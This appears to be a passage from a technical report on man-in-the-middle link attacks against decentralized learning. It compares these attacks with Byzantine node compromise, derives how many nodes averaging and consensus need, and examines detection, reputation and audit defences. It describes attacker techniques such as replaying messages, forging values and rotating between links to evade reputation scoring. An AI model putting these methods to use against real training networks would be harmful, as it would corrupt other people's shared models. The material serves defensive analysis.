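A link in decentralized learning is a logical connection, and its messages may cross many pieces of equipment that belong to other people. An attacker who controls a router on the path can read and rewrite any unprotected traffic that passes through it. An attacker can also set up a false wireless access point and wait for devices to join it, which CSO's *Meet the man-in-the-middle of your next security crisis* describes as one of several methods. Another way is to divert traffic by planting false information about which address belongs to which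 device.

Encryption closes these routes only if each device verifies whose key it is using. When two devices agree on a key without checking identities, an attacker between them can pose as each one to the other and set up a separate key with each. The attacker can then decrypt every message, change it and encrypt it again, while the connection appears secure at both ends.

Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) consider open wireless links such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth especially exposed to man-in-the-middle attacks, because no central body secures them. Their survey of security for robots, drones and vehicles that work together, *How Physicality Enables Trust*, adds that cellular networks have suffered such attacks too, and that the internal wiring of computerized cars may be vulnerable. These attacks are not specific to machine learning. A communications journal published a 25-page review of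 them, *A Survey of Man In The Middle Attacks* (2016), long before anyone used them to threaten model training.

These routes matter for the choice of limit because an attacker who uses them seldom gains only one link. If A is a hospital and the attacker controls the router at its door, the attacker controls all eight of A's links, four in each direction. In the notation above, that is $b = 4$ and $k = 8$, and a node that trims for $b = 1$ has no protection. An attacker who is only between A and E controls two links, one into each, and $b = 1$ describes that case well. A limit of one or two altered links per receiver therefore fits an attacker between pairs of devices in the middle of the network, but not one right next to a device, such as a false access point.

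Much of the work on Byzantine nodes assumes that the links are safe. *Giskard* (2026), a method for decentralized learning with many participants, assumes that cryptographic keys authenticate every channel from the outset and that messages from honest participants always arrive within a known delay. The first assumption rules out altered messages and the second rules out dropped ones, so an attacker can only target the nodes.

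### What the attacker can do there

Schmid and colleagues classify link faults by comparing what the sender sent with what the receiver got. A link is lossy if a sent message never arrives, corrupt if a different message arrives in its place, and spurious if a message arrives when the sender sent none. Other kinds of interference with a link reduce to these three, though some fit less well.

The formula in RESIST cannot represent a dropped message, because it adds a number to the message and the result is always another number. Tseng and Vaidya explicitly include dropped messages. The damage depends on how the receiver handles the missing value. If E's first message to A is dropped and A takes a plain average, it gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 instead of 3. If A trims with $b = 1$, it receives 2, 3 and 4, keeps only the 3, and averages it with its own 1 to get 2. Altering E's message could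 not have pushed A's trimmed mean below 2, so dropping it does as much harm here as any alteration could. If A instead replaces the missing value with zero, the effect is the same as an alteration with $\zeta = -5$, and the trimmed mean is again 2.

When training runs in fixed rounds, delaying a message has the same effect as dropping it, because each node waits for a set time, computes, and discards whatever arrives later. Schmid and colleagues point out that congestion and failing routers also make messages late, so a late message alone is poor evidence of an attack.

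In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and delivers it again in place of a newer one. The formula covers this case, with $\zeta$ equal to the old message minus the new. Suppose the attacker replays E's first message, 5, to A in every later round. With plain averaging and no gradient steps, all five nodes drift towards 5, E's starting model. A signature on the number alone would not prevent this, because E did write that 5 and the signature would still be valid.

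Injection means delivering a message that nobody sent. In decentralized learning, every node expects one message from each neighbour in each round, so a node that receives both a forged message and the true one must keep only one of them. If it keeps the forgery, the result is the same as an alteration. In a Sybil attack, which Gil and colleagues treat separately, the attacker adds false nodes to the network instead of interfering with communication between real ones.

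An attacker may also read messages without changing them. The Internet Society's *What Is a Man in the Middle (MITM) Attack?* counts this as a man-in-the-middle attack, and for a hospital's model the loss of privacy may be the main harm. Reading doesn't affect any average, so this report counts a link attack only when a message is changed. But reading can help the attacker choose the change. The forgery that moves A to a target $v$ in the first round, $5v - 10$, depends on the four values that A averages with E's. None of them crosses the link from E, so the attacker has to learn them elsewhere.

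Tseng and Vaidya assume an adversary who knows every node's state, every message, the algorithm and the layout of the network. An attacker who controls a single link knows far less at first, but can infer more as training goes on. After one honest round of plain averaging, all five nodes hold 3, so an attacker who reads E's message also knows what the other four hold, and can move A to any value $v$ by sending $5v - 12$. With real data the models would agree only roughly, so the attacker's estimate would also be rough. The assumption of full knowledge is therefore less unrealistic late in training than at the start.

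### What stays out of reach

The link attacker has no direct access to a node's data, gradient computation or stored model. It cannot stamp white squares on E's training images, as a Byzantine node could. It also cannot change the value that A contributes to its own average, and it does not have E's keys unless it obtained them some other way.

The attacker can influence the gradients indirectly, by moving the point at which a node computes them. After the forged 1000, node A held 202. With the loss used earlier, half the squared distance from A's starting value of 1, the gradient at 202 is 201. With step size 0.1, the next gradient step pulls A back by 20.1, so A lands on 22.7 instead of the 42.8 that averaging alone would give. A's data are intact and the loss is bowl-shaped, so the further the attack moves A, the harder the gradient pulls it back. The loss of a neural network has many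 valleys, and if a forged message moves a node into a different valley, correctly computed gradients may lead it to the bottom of that valley instead of back to the original one.

Because all the data remain honest, the goal of training stays the same. When E was Byzantine, the best attainable answer fell from 3 to 2.5, but when only links are under attack, the right answer is still 3 and E's 5 still counts toward it. *A resilient distributed optimization algorithm based on consensus of multi-agent system* (2023) reports the same contrast in simulations, where the algorithm converged to the solution of the original problem under link attacks and to that of a modified "compensation problem" under node attacks.

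Even with the right goal, nodes that hold different data generally cannot reach an exact solution under link attacks either, according to Fang and colleagues. Exact averaging requires balanced weights, and both the tampering and the trimming upset the balance. The attacker can also silence a node. If it alters all four of E's outgoing messages in every round, which $b = 1$ permits, the other nodes never learn about E's data, and the 5 has no influence on them.

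### Who modelled it first

Fang and colleagues first posted RESIST in February 2025 and wrote that far less was known about attacks on links than about attacks on nodes. Liu and colleagues agree that link attacks have received "much less attention". The comparison is fair, but the formal model of link attacks is much older than RESIST.

*Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (Tseng, 2016) traces this line of research. Santoro and Widmayer contributed its two main assumptions, that nodes are fault-free and that the set of faulty links changes from round to round. They studied undirected networks, and their necessary conditions for agreement did not match their sufficient ones. Martin Biely and colleagues then limited the number of faulty links at each node, an idea that Schmid and colleagues credit to their own earlier work with John Rushby. Tseng and Vaidya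 extended the model of changing faulty links to directed networks in which not every pair of nodes has a link, and found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a class of simple algorithms.

Tseng and Vaidya's 2014 paper comes closest to RESIST. Its nodes are all honest, and an all-knowing attacker alters or drops messages on links that may change in every round. They believed they were the first to study approximate consensus under such attacks. Approximate consensus is the averaging step of decentralized learning, repeated without gradient steps, so their model contained the only part of training that a link attacker can reach. It did not include learning, since each node held a single number and had no data or loss function. The limit on the attacker also applied to the whole network instead of each receiver.

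Research on distributed optimization took up this model in 2023, two years before RESIST. *A resilient distributed optimization algorithm based on consensus of multi-agent system* covers both node and link attacks and describes the link attack as "seldom considered before". According to Liu and colleagues, it bounds the number of altered incoming messages in each iteration, the same kind of limit as $b$. *A trust‐based resilient consensus algorithm for distributed optimization* (2023) also covers both attacks, and its defence relies on trusted nodes and links. Iqbal, Qu and Gusrialdi, in *Resilient design of continuous time distributed optimization*, study link attacks on algorithms that update continuously instead of in rounds.

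The new part in 2025 was the guarantees, since the attack model and its use in optimization already existed. Liu and colleagues describe the two side-by-side treatments from 2023 as proving that the nodes agree and that they end up in an interval set by the nodes' own best values. In the five-node example, that interval could be as wide as 1 to 5, while the right answer is 3. Fang and colleagues instead prove how fast the error shrinks and how much of it the attack can leave.

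Their explicit claims to priority are correspondingly narrow. They say they are the first to analyze link attacks for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. They also claim the first results, for these losses and for general non-convex ones, on how quickly a decentralized model under attack improves on unseen data as the nodes collect more samples. The earlier work described here contradicts neither claim. Liu and colleagues, whose paper followed in November 2025, make a similar claim for link attacks on online optimization, in which the loss functions change while the nodes are minimizing them.

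## Whether one attack model contains the other

Fang and colleagues treat Byzantine node compromise as a special case of link attacks, in which the altered links stay the same throughout training. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, instead treat the man-in-the-middle attack as a kind of Byzantine attack. Both reductions allow theorems about one attack to be applied to the other, and each is valid under its own premises. In decentralized learning, however, treating compromised nodes as compromised links requires a larger network than necessary, and treating compromised links as compromised nodes can leave no honest nodes.

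### From a Byzantine node to altered links

Suppose E is Byzantine in the five-node network. The honest nodes A to D know E only through its messages, so nothing changes for them if E is honest and an attacker on its four outgoing links replaces each message with the one the Byzantine E would have sent. Each honest node then has one altered incoming link. In general, replacing the messages of $f$ Byzantine nodes in this way alters at most $f$ incoming links at any honest node, because a node has only one link to each neighbour. A static link attack with $b = f$ can therefore reproduce the effect of any fixed set of $f$ Byzantine nodes.

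The training goals must match too, and the Byzantine goal leaves out E's loss. Fang and colleagues therefore give the honest stand-in for E a constant loss function, which has zero gradient and so doesn't shift the minimum. The five-node average loss is then four fifths of the average over A to D, plus a constant, and both have their minimum at 2.5. Fang and colleagues also require agreement only among A to D, so the stand-in's final model doesn't matter.

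It remains to show that link-attack theorems describe what happens to A to D. Suppose E sends A the value 3.5, which is false but not extreme. Node A receives 2, 3, 4 and 3.5, discards 2 and 4, and averages 3, 3.5 and its own 1 to get 2.5. Because 3.5 is halfway between C's 3 and D's 4, A would get the same result by giving weight 1/3 to its own value, 1/2 to C's, 1/6 to D's and nothing to E's. The same rewriting works for any false value that survives trimming. The $b$ values discarded above it cannot all be false, and neither can the $b$ discarded below it, so it lies between two honest values and equals a weighted average of them.

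Fang and colleagues collect these weights in a matrix with one row for each receiver and one column for each sender. With the Byzantine nodes listed last, it has the form

$$Y(t) \;=\; \begin{pmatrix} H(t) & 0 \\ \ast & \ast \end{pmatrix}$$

The block $H(t)$ holds the weights that honest nodes give one another. The zeros mean that honest nodes give no weight to Byzantine ones, and the bottom rows can contain anything. The product of two matrices of this form has the same form, so over any number of rounds the honest nodes' models depend only on honest nodes' earlier models and gradients. The attacker still has some influence, because its messages affect the entries of $H(t)$. In the example, it made A give C three times as much weight as D.

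Fang and colleagues call the embedding "purely analytical". It shows that the same equations govern the honest nodes' models in both cases, but it does not turn a network with bad nodes into the same network with bad links. The idea predates decentralized learning. In *Randomization Can Be a Healer*, Moniz, Neves and colleagues describe it as part of the model that Santoro and Widmayer introduced in 1989. That model represents a crashed computer as lost messages and a hijacked one as altered messages.

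### Blaming the sender

The reverse reduction treats each altered message as if the sending node had altered it. Nadendla and colleagues study sensors that each report one symbol to a fusion centre, which combines the reports. An attacker between a sensor and the centre intercepts the true report and delivers a false one in the sensor's name. The centre cannot tell whether the sensor sent a false report or an attacker changed a true one.

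An altered link can be treated as a compromised sensor here without losing any information, because each sensor has only one outgoing link and the centre is the only receiver. The number of compromised sensors therefore equals the number of altered links. For example, Nadendla and colleagues prove that an attacker who does not know how the sensors round their measurements must control half of them to make one-bit reports worthless, and 99.6 per cent to do the same to eight-bit reports. The same percentages apply to links.

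In decentralized learning, a node has many outgoing links, and the attacker may alter only one of them. Treating the sender as Byzantine is still valid, since a Byzantine node may equivocate and lie to only one neighbour, but it can make too many nodes Byzantine. Suppose a network has five nodes, and the attacker alters the messages from A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A. Each node has only one altered incoming link, but each is also the sender of an altered message, so all five count as Byzantine. A theorem about honest nodes then gives no guarantee for this network.

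The attack is mild. In an example where the nodes start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the attacker writes 1000 into all five messages in every round, and every node uses the trimmed mean with $b = 1$. After one round, the values are 2.67, 3.67, 4, 3.67 and 3.33. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from 4 to 1.33, and then to 0.33 after another round. The nodes still agree, and no value leaves the starting range, but they settle near 3.7 instead of 3 because each node keeps discarding its lowest honest value along with the 1000.

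Treating whichever end of each altered link is more convenient as Byzantine helps only a little. Each node in the ring touches two altered links, so it takes three Byzantine nodes to account for all five links. That leaves two honest nodes, while a network of five can tolerate at most one Byzantine node. Schmid and colleagues give the same example with four nodes that each lose one incoming and one outgoing message, where at most two nodes can still count as correct. Treating the receiver as Byzantine works well when an attacker alters only the messages sent to one node. If all of A's incoming messages are altered, for example, treating A as Byzantine accounts for all four altered links.

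Schmid and colleagues also calculate how quickly this kind of accounting breaks down when links fail by accident. Suppose each link among 40 nodes fails independently one time in ten. By their formula, the chance that some group of 20 nodes has had no failed links within it after two rounds is below one in $10^{23}$.

Reducing link attacks to Byzantine node attacks fails even for static attacks, because a node in a decentralized network has several receivers and the attacker can choose among them. The ring attack above is static and alters all five links at once, so all five nodes must be counted as Byzantine. Fang and colleagues object that Nadendla and colleagues can make the reduction only because they assume a static attack. A moving attack does make the problem worse, since an attacker who alters just one link per round, going round the ring, forces all five nodes to be counted as Byzantine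 after five rounds.

### Four nodes that never agree

Overcounting matters because a link attack can do damage that the same number of Byzantine nodes could not. For example, suppose that in a network of four nodes, A and B hold 0, C and D hold 1, and all four use the trimmed mean with $b = 1$. The attacker changes C's messages to A and B to −1 and A's messages to C and D to 2, so each node receives one altered message.

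| Node | Holds | Receives from the other three | Keeps | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 from B, −1 from C (altered), 1 from D | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 from A, −1 from C (altered), 1 from D | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 from A (altered), 0 from B, 1 from D | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 from A (altered), 0 from B, 1 from C | 1 | 1 |

Every node gets back the value it already had. If the attacker repeats this every round, the two pairs stay at 0 and 1.

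Replacing the trimmed mean with a different averaging rule does not help if the rule must always return a value within the range of the nodes' true values. Node A holds 0 and receives 0, −1 and 1, and it knows that one message may be false. If the −1 is false, the true values may all lie between 0 and 1, so A must not go below 0. If the 1 is false, they may all lie between −1 and 0, so A must not go above 0. A cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to stay at 0. The same reasoning keeps B at 0 and C and D at 1. Tseng and Vaidya use this argument to prove which networks can reach approximate agreement when the attacker controls a limited number of links in the whole network.

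A single Byzantine node could not keep the others from agreeing in this way. Suppose C is Byzantine and again sends −1 to A and B, which stay at 0. D receives 0 from both A and B, so the median of the three values it receives is 0 whatever C sends. D therefore moves from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. The three honest nodes converge to 0 instead of their true average of 1/3.

Reproducing the link attack would take two Byzantine nodes, A and C, which is more than a network of four can tolerate. The link attacker does better than an attacker who takes over C because it can use C's outgoing links to mislead A and B while A's altered message holds C at 1. Taking over C also gives control of its outgoing links, but C then no longer counts as a victim, since only honest nodes are required to agree. The link attacker alters the same links in every round, so its advantage does not come from moving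 between links.

Schmid and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can escape this, even if its nodes remember everything they have received. They imagine eight computers, two running the program of each of the nodes A, B, C and D, with one computer of each pair starting at 0 and the other at 1. They wire these as the corners of a cube so that every computer has exactly one neighbour running each of the other three programs. The four computers on one face start at 0, and the four on the opposite face start at 1.

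Each corner has one neighbour outside its face, so to the four computers on any face, the situation looks like a network of four in which each node has one altered incoming link. If the algorithm works, the face of zeros must settle on 0 and the face of ones on 1. A third face borders both, and on it A and B start at 0 while C and D start at 1. This face is also a valid network of four with one altered incoming link per node. A and B receive the same messages whichever face we consider, so they still settle on 0, and C and D likewise settle on 1.

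Schmid and colleagues state the result for exact agreement, but the argument also rules out approximate agreement because the two pairs end a full unit apart. The attacker never alters two links from the same sender, so limiting it to one outgoing link per node would not help. The argument assumes unsigned messages, because the attacker has to deliver what a node would have sent from a different starting value.

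### How many nodes averaging needs

The four-node example shows that, in general, an attacker has to split the network into two groups that do not influence each other. The trimmed mean discards $2b$ received values. In the worst case, a node loses $b$ links to the attacker and $b$ more because trimming discards honest values along with the false ones. A filtered graph is the network that remains after removing $2b$ incoming links at every node. Many filtered graphs are possible, depending on which links are removed, and the one that describes the network's actual behaviour can change from round to round.

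A source component of such a graph is a group of nodes that can all reach one another and that receives no links from outside the group. Every directed graph has at least one. If a filtered graph has exactly one, its members can eventually influence every node, and repeated averaging brings the models together. If it has two, neither can influence the other, and the attacker can freeze them as in the example. With four nodes and $b = 1$, each node has three incoming links and keeps one. If A and B keep the links from each other, and C and D do the same, the two pairs are separate source components. Fang and colleagues therefore assume that every filtered graph has exactly one source component and that it contains more than one node.

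In a fully connected network of $M$ nodes, each node has $M - 1$ incoming links and keeps $M - 1 - 2b$ of them. A source component includes every sender whose link a member keeps, so it contains at least $M - 2b$ nodes. Two source components can fit in the network only if $2(M - 2b) \le M$, that is, if $M \le 4b$. With $b$ altered links per receiver, averaging therefore needs at least $4b + 1$ nodes to be safe.

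With $f$ Byzantine nodes, an honest node again loses up to $2f$ links, because $f$ lead from Byzantine nodes and trimming may discard $f$ honest values. A source component again has at least $M - 2f$ members. But only the $M - f$ honest nodes have to agree, so two components fit only if $2(M - 2f) \le M - f$, that is, if $M \le 3f$. The requirement is then $M \ge 3f + 1$. The link attack is harder to resist because the remaining links must connect $f$ more nodes.

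This also shows a drawback of Fang and colleagues' embedding, which treats the Byzantine nodes as honest nodes with altered links and so requires enough connections for all $M$ nodes. Their theorem covers $f$ Byzantine nodes in a fully connected network only if $M \ge 4f + 1$. It gives no guarantee for four nodes with one Byzantine, although the trimmed mean works in that case.

When the attacker instead has $k$ altered links in the whole network, Tseng and Vaidya give the exact condition. Remove any $k$ links, to represent the altered ones, and then up to $k$ more incoming links at each node, to represent trimming. Every network that can result must have exactly one source component. To cut a group of $a$ nodes off from the other $M - a$, one must remove $a(M - a)$ links. The allowance of $k$ at each node covers $ak$ of these, and the $k$ altered links have to cover the rest:

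$$a\,(M - a - k) \;\le\; k$$

If $M = 2k + 2$, the left side is $a(k + 2 - a)$, which is at least $k + 1$ for every group of 1 to $k + 1$ nodes. One of any two separate groups has at most $k + 1$ nodes, so the attacker cannot split the network. If $M = 2k + 1$, the left side equals $k$ for a single node, so the attacker can isolate it. A fully connected network therefore needs at least $2k + 2$ nodes, which agrees with Tseng and Vaidya's finding that every node must have at least $2k + 1$ incoming links.

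The attack that needs the fewest links under this limit targets one victim. If half of a node's incoming links carry false values, the node cannot tell which half is correct. *Distributed Source Coding in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* (2007) mentions a similar limit, that two nodes joined by several links can communicate as long as an intruder controls fewer than half of the links.

The table compares the three requirements for fully connected networks.

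| Attacker | Nodes needed | For 1 | For 2 | For 10 | Most that 100 nodes can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ Byzantine nodes | $3f + 1$ | 4 | 7 | 31 | 33 |
| $b$ altered links per receiver | $4b + 1$ | 5 | 9 | 41 | 24 |
| $k$ altered links in total | $2k + 2$ | 4 | 6 | 22 | 49 |

A network of 100 nodes can withstand 2,400 altered links if 24 lead to each node, but not 50 if they all lead to the same node. The number of altered links alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

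The table also shows that both reductions work poorly when the limit on attacks applies to the whole network. One Byzantine node among $M$ has $M - 1$ outgoing links, and resisting that many altered links would require $2(M - 1) + 2 = 2M$ nodes, twice as many as the network has. In the other direction, ten altered links with ten different senders become ten Byzantine nodes, which require 31 nodes under the Byzantine theory, although 22 are enough to resist ten altered links.

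Agreement also does not guarantee that the nodes learn from all the data. Tseng and Vaidya describe a network in which A, B, C and D are fully connected and a fifth node, E, receives messages from B, C and D but has no outgoing links. All five nodes agree even if one link is altered, but E's value never affects the result. In a training network, the models would agree without E's data. Even in a fully connected network, the nodes agree on a weighted average of their models, and Fang and colleagues guarantee only that the weights are not negative and add up to one, which allows some of them to be zero.

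### When the nodes must agree exactly

Some protocols need exact consensus rather than the approximate agreement that averaging gives, for instance when nodes must all accept or all reject an update.

Santoro and Widmayer proved that no deterministic algorithm can reach exact agreement among $M$ nodes if the attacker may alter $\lfloor M/2 \rfloor$ messages per round, or delete $M - 1$, even when all of them come from the same sender. According to Schmid and colleagues, algorithms that finish in a fixed number of rounds exist below both limits. If the attacker may alter $k$ messages per round, being below the limit means $k < \lfloor M/2 \rfloor$, or $M \ge 2k + 2$. Exact agreement therefore needs no more nodes than averaging does when the limit on altered messages applies to the whole network.

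Under a limit per receiver with $b = 1$, the attacker may alter everything that E sends in one round, everything that A sends in the next, and so on. Santoro and Widmayer's result rules out exact consensus against such an attacker in a network of any size, while approximate agreement needs only five nodes. If the attacker had to target the same sender in every round, four nodes would be enough for exact consensus, because the attack would amount to one ordinary Byzantine node.

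These impossibility results apply to deterministic algorithms. Moniz and colleagues exceed the limit on lost messages by letting undecided nodes flip coins. If four of five nodes must decide, their protocol makes progress in rounds that lose up to five messages, compared with three for any deterministic algorithm. Nodes that decide always agree, however many messages are lost. The protocol handles lost messages but not altered ones.

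Schmid and colleagues make deterministic consensus possible again by limiting how many outgoing links, as well as incoming links, the attacker can alter at each node. If both limits are $b$, exact consensus among $M$ nodes is possible if and only if $M \ge 4b + 1$. For example, suppose $b = 1$ and node E sends its value to all five nodes, including itself. The attacker can alter at most one copy, so at least four nodes receive the true value. Every node then forwards what it received from E. Node A gets five reports. One may be wrong because the reporting node received a false value, and another because the attacker altered the report on its way to A, so at least three are right and A can take the majority value. For general $b$, at most $2b$ reports are wrong, so guaranteeing a correct majority takes more than $4b$ nodes.

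This relaying removes the link attack, so the nodes can run any consensus algorithm as if the network were reliable. Doing so takes twice as many rounds and far more traffic, because each node also has to forward the other nodes' messages. Relaying fails if the attacker can alter all of E's outgoing messages, because then four of the five nodes start out with false values. Lost messages are easier to handle than altered ones, and $2b + 1$ nodes suffice if the attacker can delete up to $b$ messages at each sender and receiver but cannot alter any.

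Schmid and colleagues derive from these results a threshold that separates the two kinds of attack. A sender does full Byzantine damage when it can deliver false values to a majority of the correct nodes. If it reaches fewer, it does no more harm than a few faulty links. With nine nodes, for instance, an optimal algorithm still finishes in two rounds when two senders can each mislead only two receivers per round, but it needs three rounds when two nodes are fully Byzantine.

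### What each re-description leaves out

Counting nodes and links does not determine whose data the final model should reflect. Suppose the attacker alters only the message from E to A, but an analyst treats E as Byzantine. The analyst's target is then 2.5, which leaves out E's data, so the correct answer of 3 appears to be off by 0.5. Byzantine guarantees also don't cover the model that E ends up with. If E is a hospital whose outgoing messages someone else is altering, it still needs a usable model.

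The reverse mistake is to apply a link-attack theorem to Byzantine nodes without the constant loss that Fang and colleagues substitute. If E is Byzantine, the theorem would then appear to guarantee an answer near 3, which no algorithm can achieve.

Cryptographic keys separate the two attacks more sharply. A link attacker can imitate a Byzantine node E only if E's neighbours accept the attacker's messages as E's. When messages are signed, this requires E's key, so an attacker without the key can imitate E only if messages are unsigned. Modelling every altered message as coming from a Byzantine sender assumes that the attacker has keys it never stole. An analyst who did this would wrongly conclude that signatures are useless against link attacks, because a Byzantine node can sign whatever it sends.

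Both reductions are harder to apply when the attacked nodes or links change over time. Fang and colleagues embed only a fixed set of Byzantine nodes, using a constant loss for each. This does not extend naturally to a node that is Byzantine for ten rounds and honest for the next hundred, because its data are sound and there is no good reason to drop its loss from the objective. Its stored model may also be corrupted when it becomes honest again, whereas a link attacker can never write directly to a node's memory. In the other direction, an analyst can treat the senders of altered messages as Byzantine only for the round in which the alteration occurs. This keeps the set of Byzantine nodes from growing over time, but that set now changes between rounds, a case that much of the theory of Byzantine nodes does not cover.

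## Whether altered links are harder to detect than compromised nodes

Treating an altered link as a compromised node leads to a weaker theorem in analysis, and during training it may cause a defender to cut off an honest device.

Altered links seem harder to detect than compromised nodes because there is no bad device to find. Liu and colleagues make the weaker claim that link attacks pose "distinct challenges for detection and mitigation", since the senders are honest and the receivers typically do not know which links carry false messages. The sender's other messages are true, so its record looks good, and the attacker can move to another link before a pattern forms. Auditing any node's data or computation reveals nothing wrong, and honest nodes differ enough for a moderate change to pass as normal.

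Whether altered links are harder to detect than compromised nodes depends partly on what "detect" means. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) distinguishes detecting that something is wrong from identifying who is responsible. An attack is undetectable at a node if some set of honest starting values would have produced the same messages there, and unidentifiable if a different set of culprits could have produced them. Gil and colleagues point out that a system can sometimes tolerate an attack without detecting it or identifying who is responsible. The trimmed mean, for example, discards a forged value of 1000 without establishing who forged it.

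A node can detect an attack without being able to locate it. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes a six-node network in which every path from node 2 to node 6 runs through node 4 or node 5. When node 4 adds errors to its updates, node 6 receives the same values as it would if node 5 were at fault and the nodes had started with different values. To recover every starting value despite $f$ malicious nodes, a node needs at least $2f + 1$ separate paths from each of the others. One malicious node therefore requires three separate paths, but there are only two from node 2 to node 6.

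### What hides an altered link

Suppose an attacker alters only E's message to A in the five-node network. B, C and D receive true messages from E and have no reason to doubt it. An attacker who controls E can get the same result by lying to A and following the protocol with everyone else. E's correct behavior toward B, C and D therefore rules out a compromised E that also lies to them, but not one that lies only to A. A link attack can be easier to expose because E is honest. If A and E can compare records over a route that the attacker does not control, E will report that it sent 5, whereas a compromised E would confirm the false value.

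A receiver may also not know that a neighbour is compromised, so its ignorance does not distinguish altered links from Byzantine nodes. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) assumes that honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours, if any, are adversarial. Yang and colleagues call the Byzantine model one of the hardest to defend against because attackers can take over nodes undetected.

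Differences between the nodes' data also hide both attacks equally well. Suppose the attacker changes E's message to A from 5 to 10, which could be the honest value of a hospital with unusual data. With plain averaging, A computes 4 while the others compute 3. If the nodes only averaged, A could notice the problem one round later, because all five should have averaged the same numbers but the others report 3. But in training, each node also takes a gradient step on private data, so A cannot predict what an honest neighbour will send, and a gap between 3 and 4 may just come from the neighbours' data. The check would work better in RESIST, which can run several averaging rounds between gradient steps.

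Moving between links gives the attacker an advantage because many defences score neighbours on their past behaviour. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a framework for decentralized learning, counts good and bad outcomes for each peer, starting from one of each, and uses the share of good ones as the peer's reputation. It also discounts old outcomes, which this example ignores. Suppose A scored its four neighbours this way for 20 rounds and somehow recorded every altered message as a bad outcome. If the attacker stayed on the link from E, E's score would fall to 1/22, or 0.05, and the other three would rise to 0.95. If the attacker took the four incoming links in turn, all four neighbours would score 16/22, or 0.73. No neighbour would stand out, although A received an altered message in every round.

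A single Byzantine neighbour could dilute its record in the same way by sending false messages in only one round out of four, but it would then leave A unattacked in the other three. To attack A in every round and spread the blame evenly across its neighbours, a node attacker would have to take over all four, one after another. An attacker on the router that connects A to the network already controls all four links. *Resilient Primal-Dual Optimization Algorithms for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2020) includes this kind of attack for devices that report to a coordinator. It calls a changing set of compromised channels "dynamic impersonation" and treats it separately from the static case.

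Audits distinguish the two attacks most clearly. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is an audit system for distributed software in which every node keeps a secure log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other node can request the log, replay it on a correct copy of the software and compare the results. If E is Byzantine and sends numbers the software would not have produced, the replay exposes it. If an attacker instead alters E's 5 to 1000 on the way to A, E's replay correctly yields 5, and A's replay correctly turns an input of 1000 into 202. Both nodes pass, and only a comparison of their logs exposes the attack, because E's log records a 5 where A's records a 1000.

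This advantage is limited in practice because replaying a gradient step requires the node's training data, which decentralized learning is meant to keep private. An audit also cannot establish whether the data are true, so a Byzantine node that trains correctly on false data can pass the audit.

A link attack is harder to locate because it can move between links and because audits of the nodes find nothing wrong. Neither factor makes its effects less visible, and a node attacker can hide better in one respect.

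### The lie that nobody can detect

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a single Byzantine node can steer a whole network to any value without detection if the network uses an algorithm that finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest. The proof assumes that the local losses can be any convex functions with bounded slopes.

The attacker invents a loss function for its node whose slope at the target value cancels the sum of the other nodes' slopes there, so that the target minimizes the average loss. It then follows the algorithm exactly, as though the invented loss were real. Since an honest node could have had that loss, the other nodes receive the same messages they would receive in a network without an attacker. An algorithm that finds the correct minimum in that network will therefore also converge to the attacker's target.

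In the five-node example, suppose the attacker controls E and wants everyone to reach 4. At 4, the slopes of the losses at A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. E therefore needs a slope of −6, so it claims that its data favour 10 instead of 5. Strictly, the theorem requires capping the slopes of these squared losses far from the data. If the nodes know that honest values never exceed 10, 4 is the furthest the attacker can push them without exposing itself. *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021) uses such a limit and treats any neighbour outside a fixed safety interval as malicious.

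This lie is much harder for a link attacker to imitate. Suppose the attacker changes all four of E's outgoing messages to 10. In the first round, A to D compute 4, but E, which averages its true 5, computes 3. In the next round, E receives a 4 from every neighbour. E now has evidence that something is wrong and, being honest, can report it, whereas a Byzantine E would have kept quiet. To hide the attack from E, the attacker must also control E's four incoming links and replace the true messages with those of four invented neighbours that respond to E's 5. It must then keep two false versions of events consistent, one for E and one for the other nodes.

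To hide completely, an attacker must therefore control either one node or eight links. An attacker who controls the router connecting a hospital to the network can alter all eight, but an attacker limited to altering one incoming link per node cannot.

### When two nodes disagree about a message

Suppose B reports that it sent 2 to A, and A reports that it received 7. A's report may be false, B may have sent 7 and denied it, or an attacker may have altered the message on the way. If D is comparing the reports, it is also possible that A received 2 and reported it truthfully, but the attacker altered that report on its way to D.

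An obvious next step is to ask C what it received from B. The table shows which explanations remain possible after C answers, assuming C's report is genuine, and what a valid signature would add.

| Explanation | C received 2 from B | C received 7 from B | A has a 7 with B's valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report is false | Possible | Only with a second fault | Ruled out |
| B sent 7 to A | Possible, if B sent C a different value | Possible | Confirmed, unless someone stole B's key |
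| An attacker altered B's message to A | Possible | Only with a second altered message | Ruled out |

If C received 2, the echo rules out only the possibility that B sent 7 to everyone. If the nodes communicated by radio, B could not send different values to A and C, so the disagreement would have to come from A or from the link.

The echo is more useful for recovering the value than for finding the source of the error. If C, D and E all report 2, A can use 2 and continue training without knowing where the 7 came from. This relaying, described earlier, works when the attacker can alter only a few of each sender's messages.

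If C received 7, B looks suspect, but the attacker could plausibly have altered a second message. Even $b = 1$ lets the attacker change all four of B's outgoing messages to 7. Every echo then contradicts B, and B loses the vote four to one even though it sent 2 every time.

### How honest nodes come to be excluded

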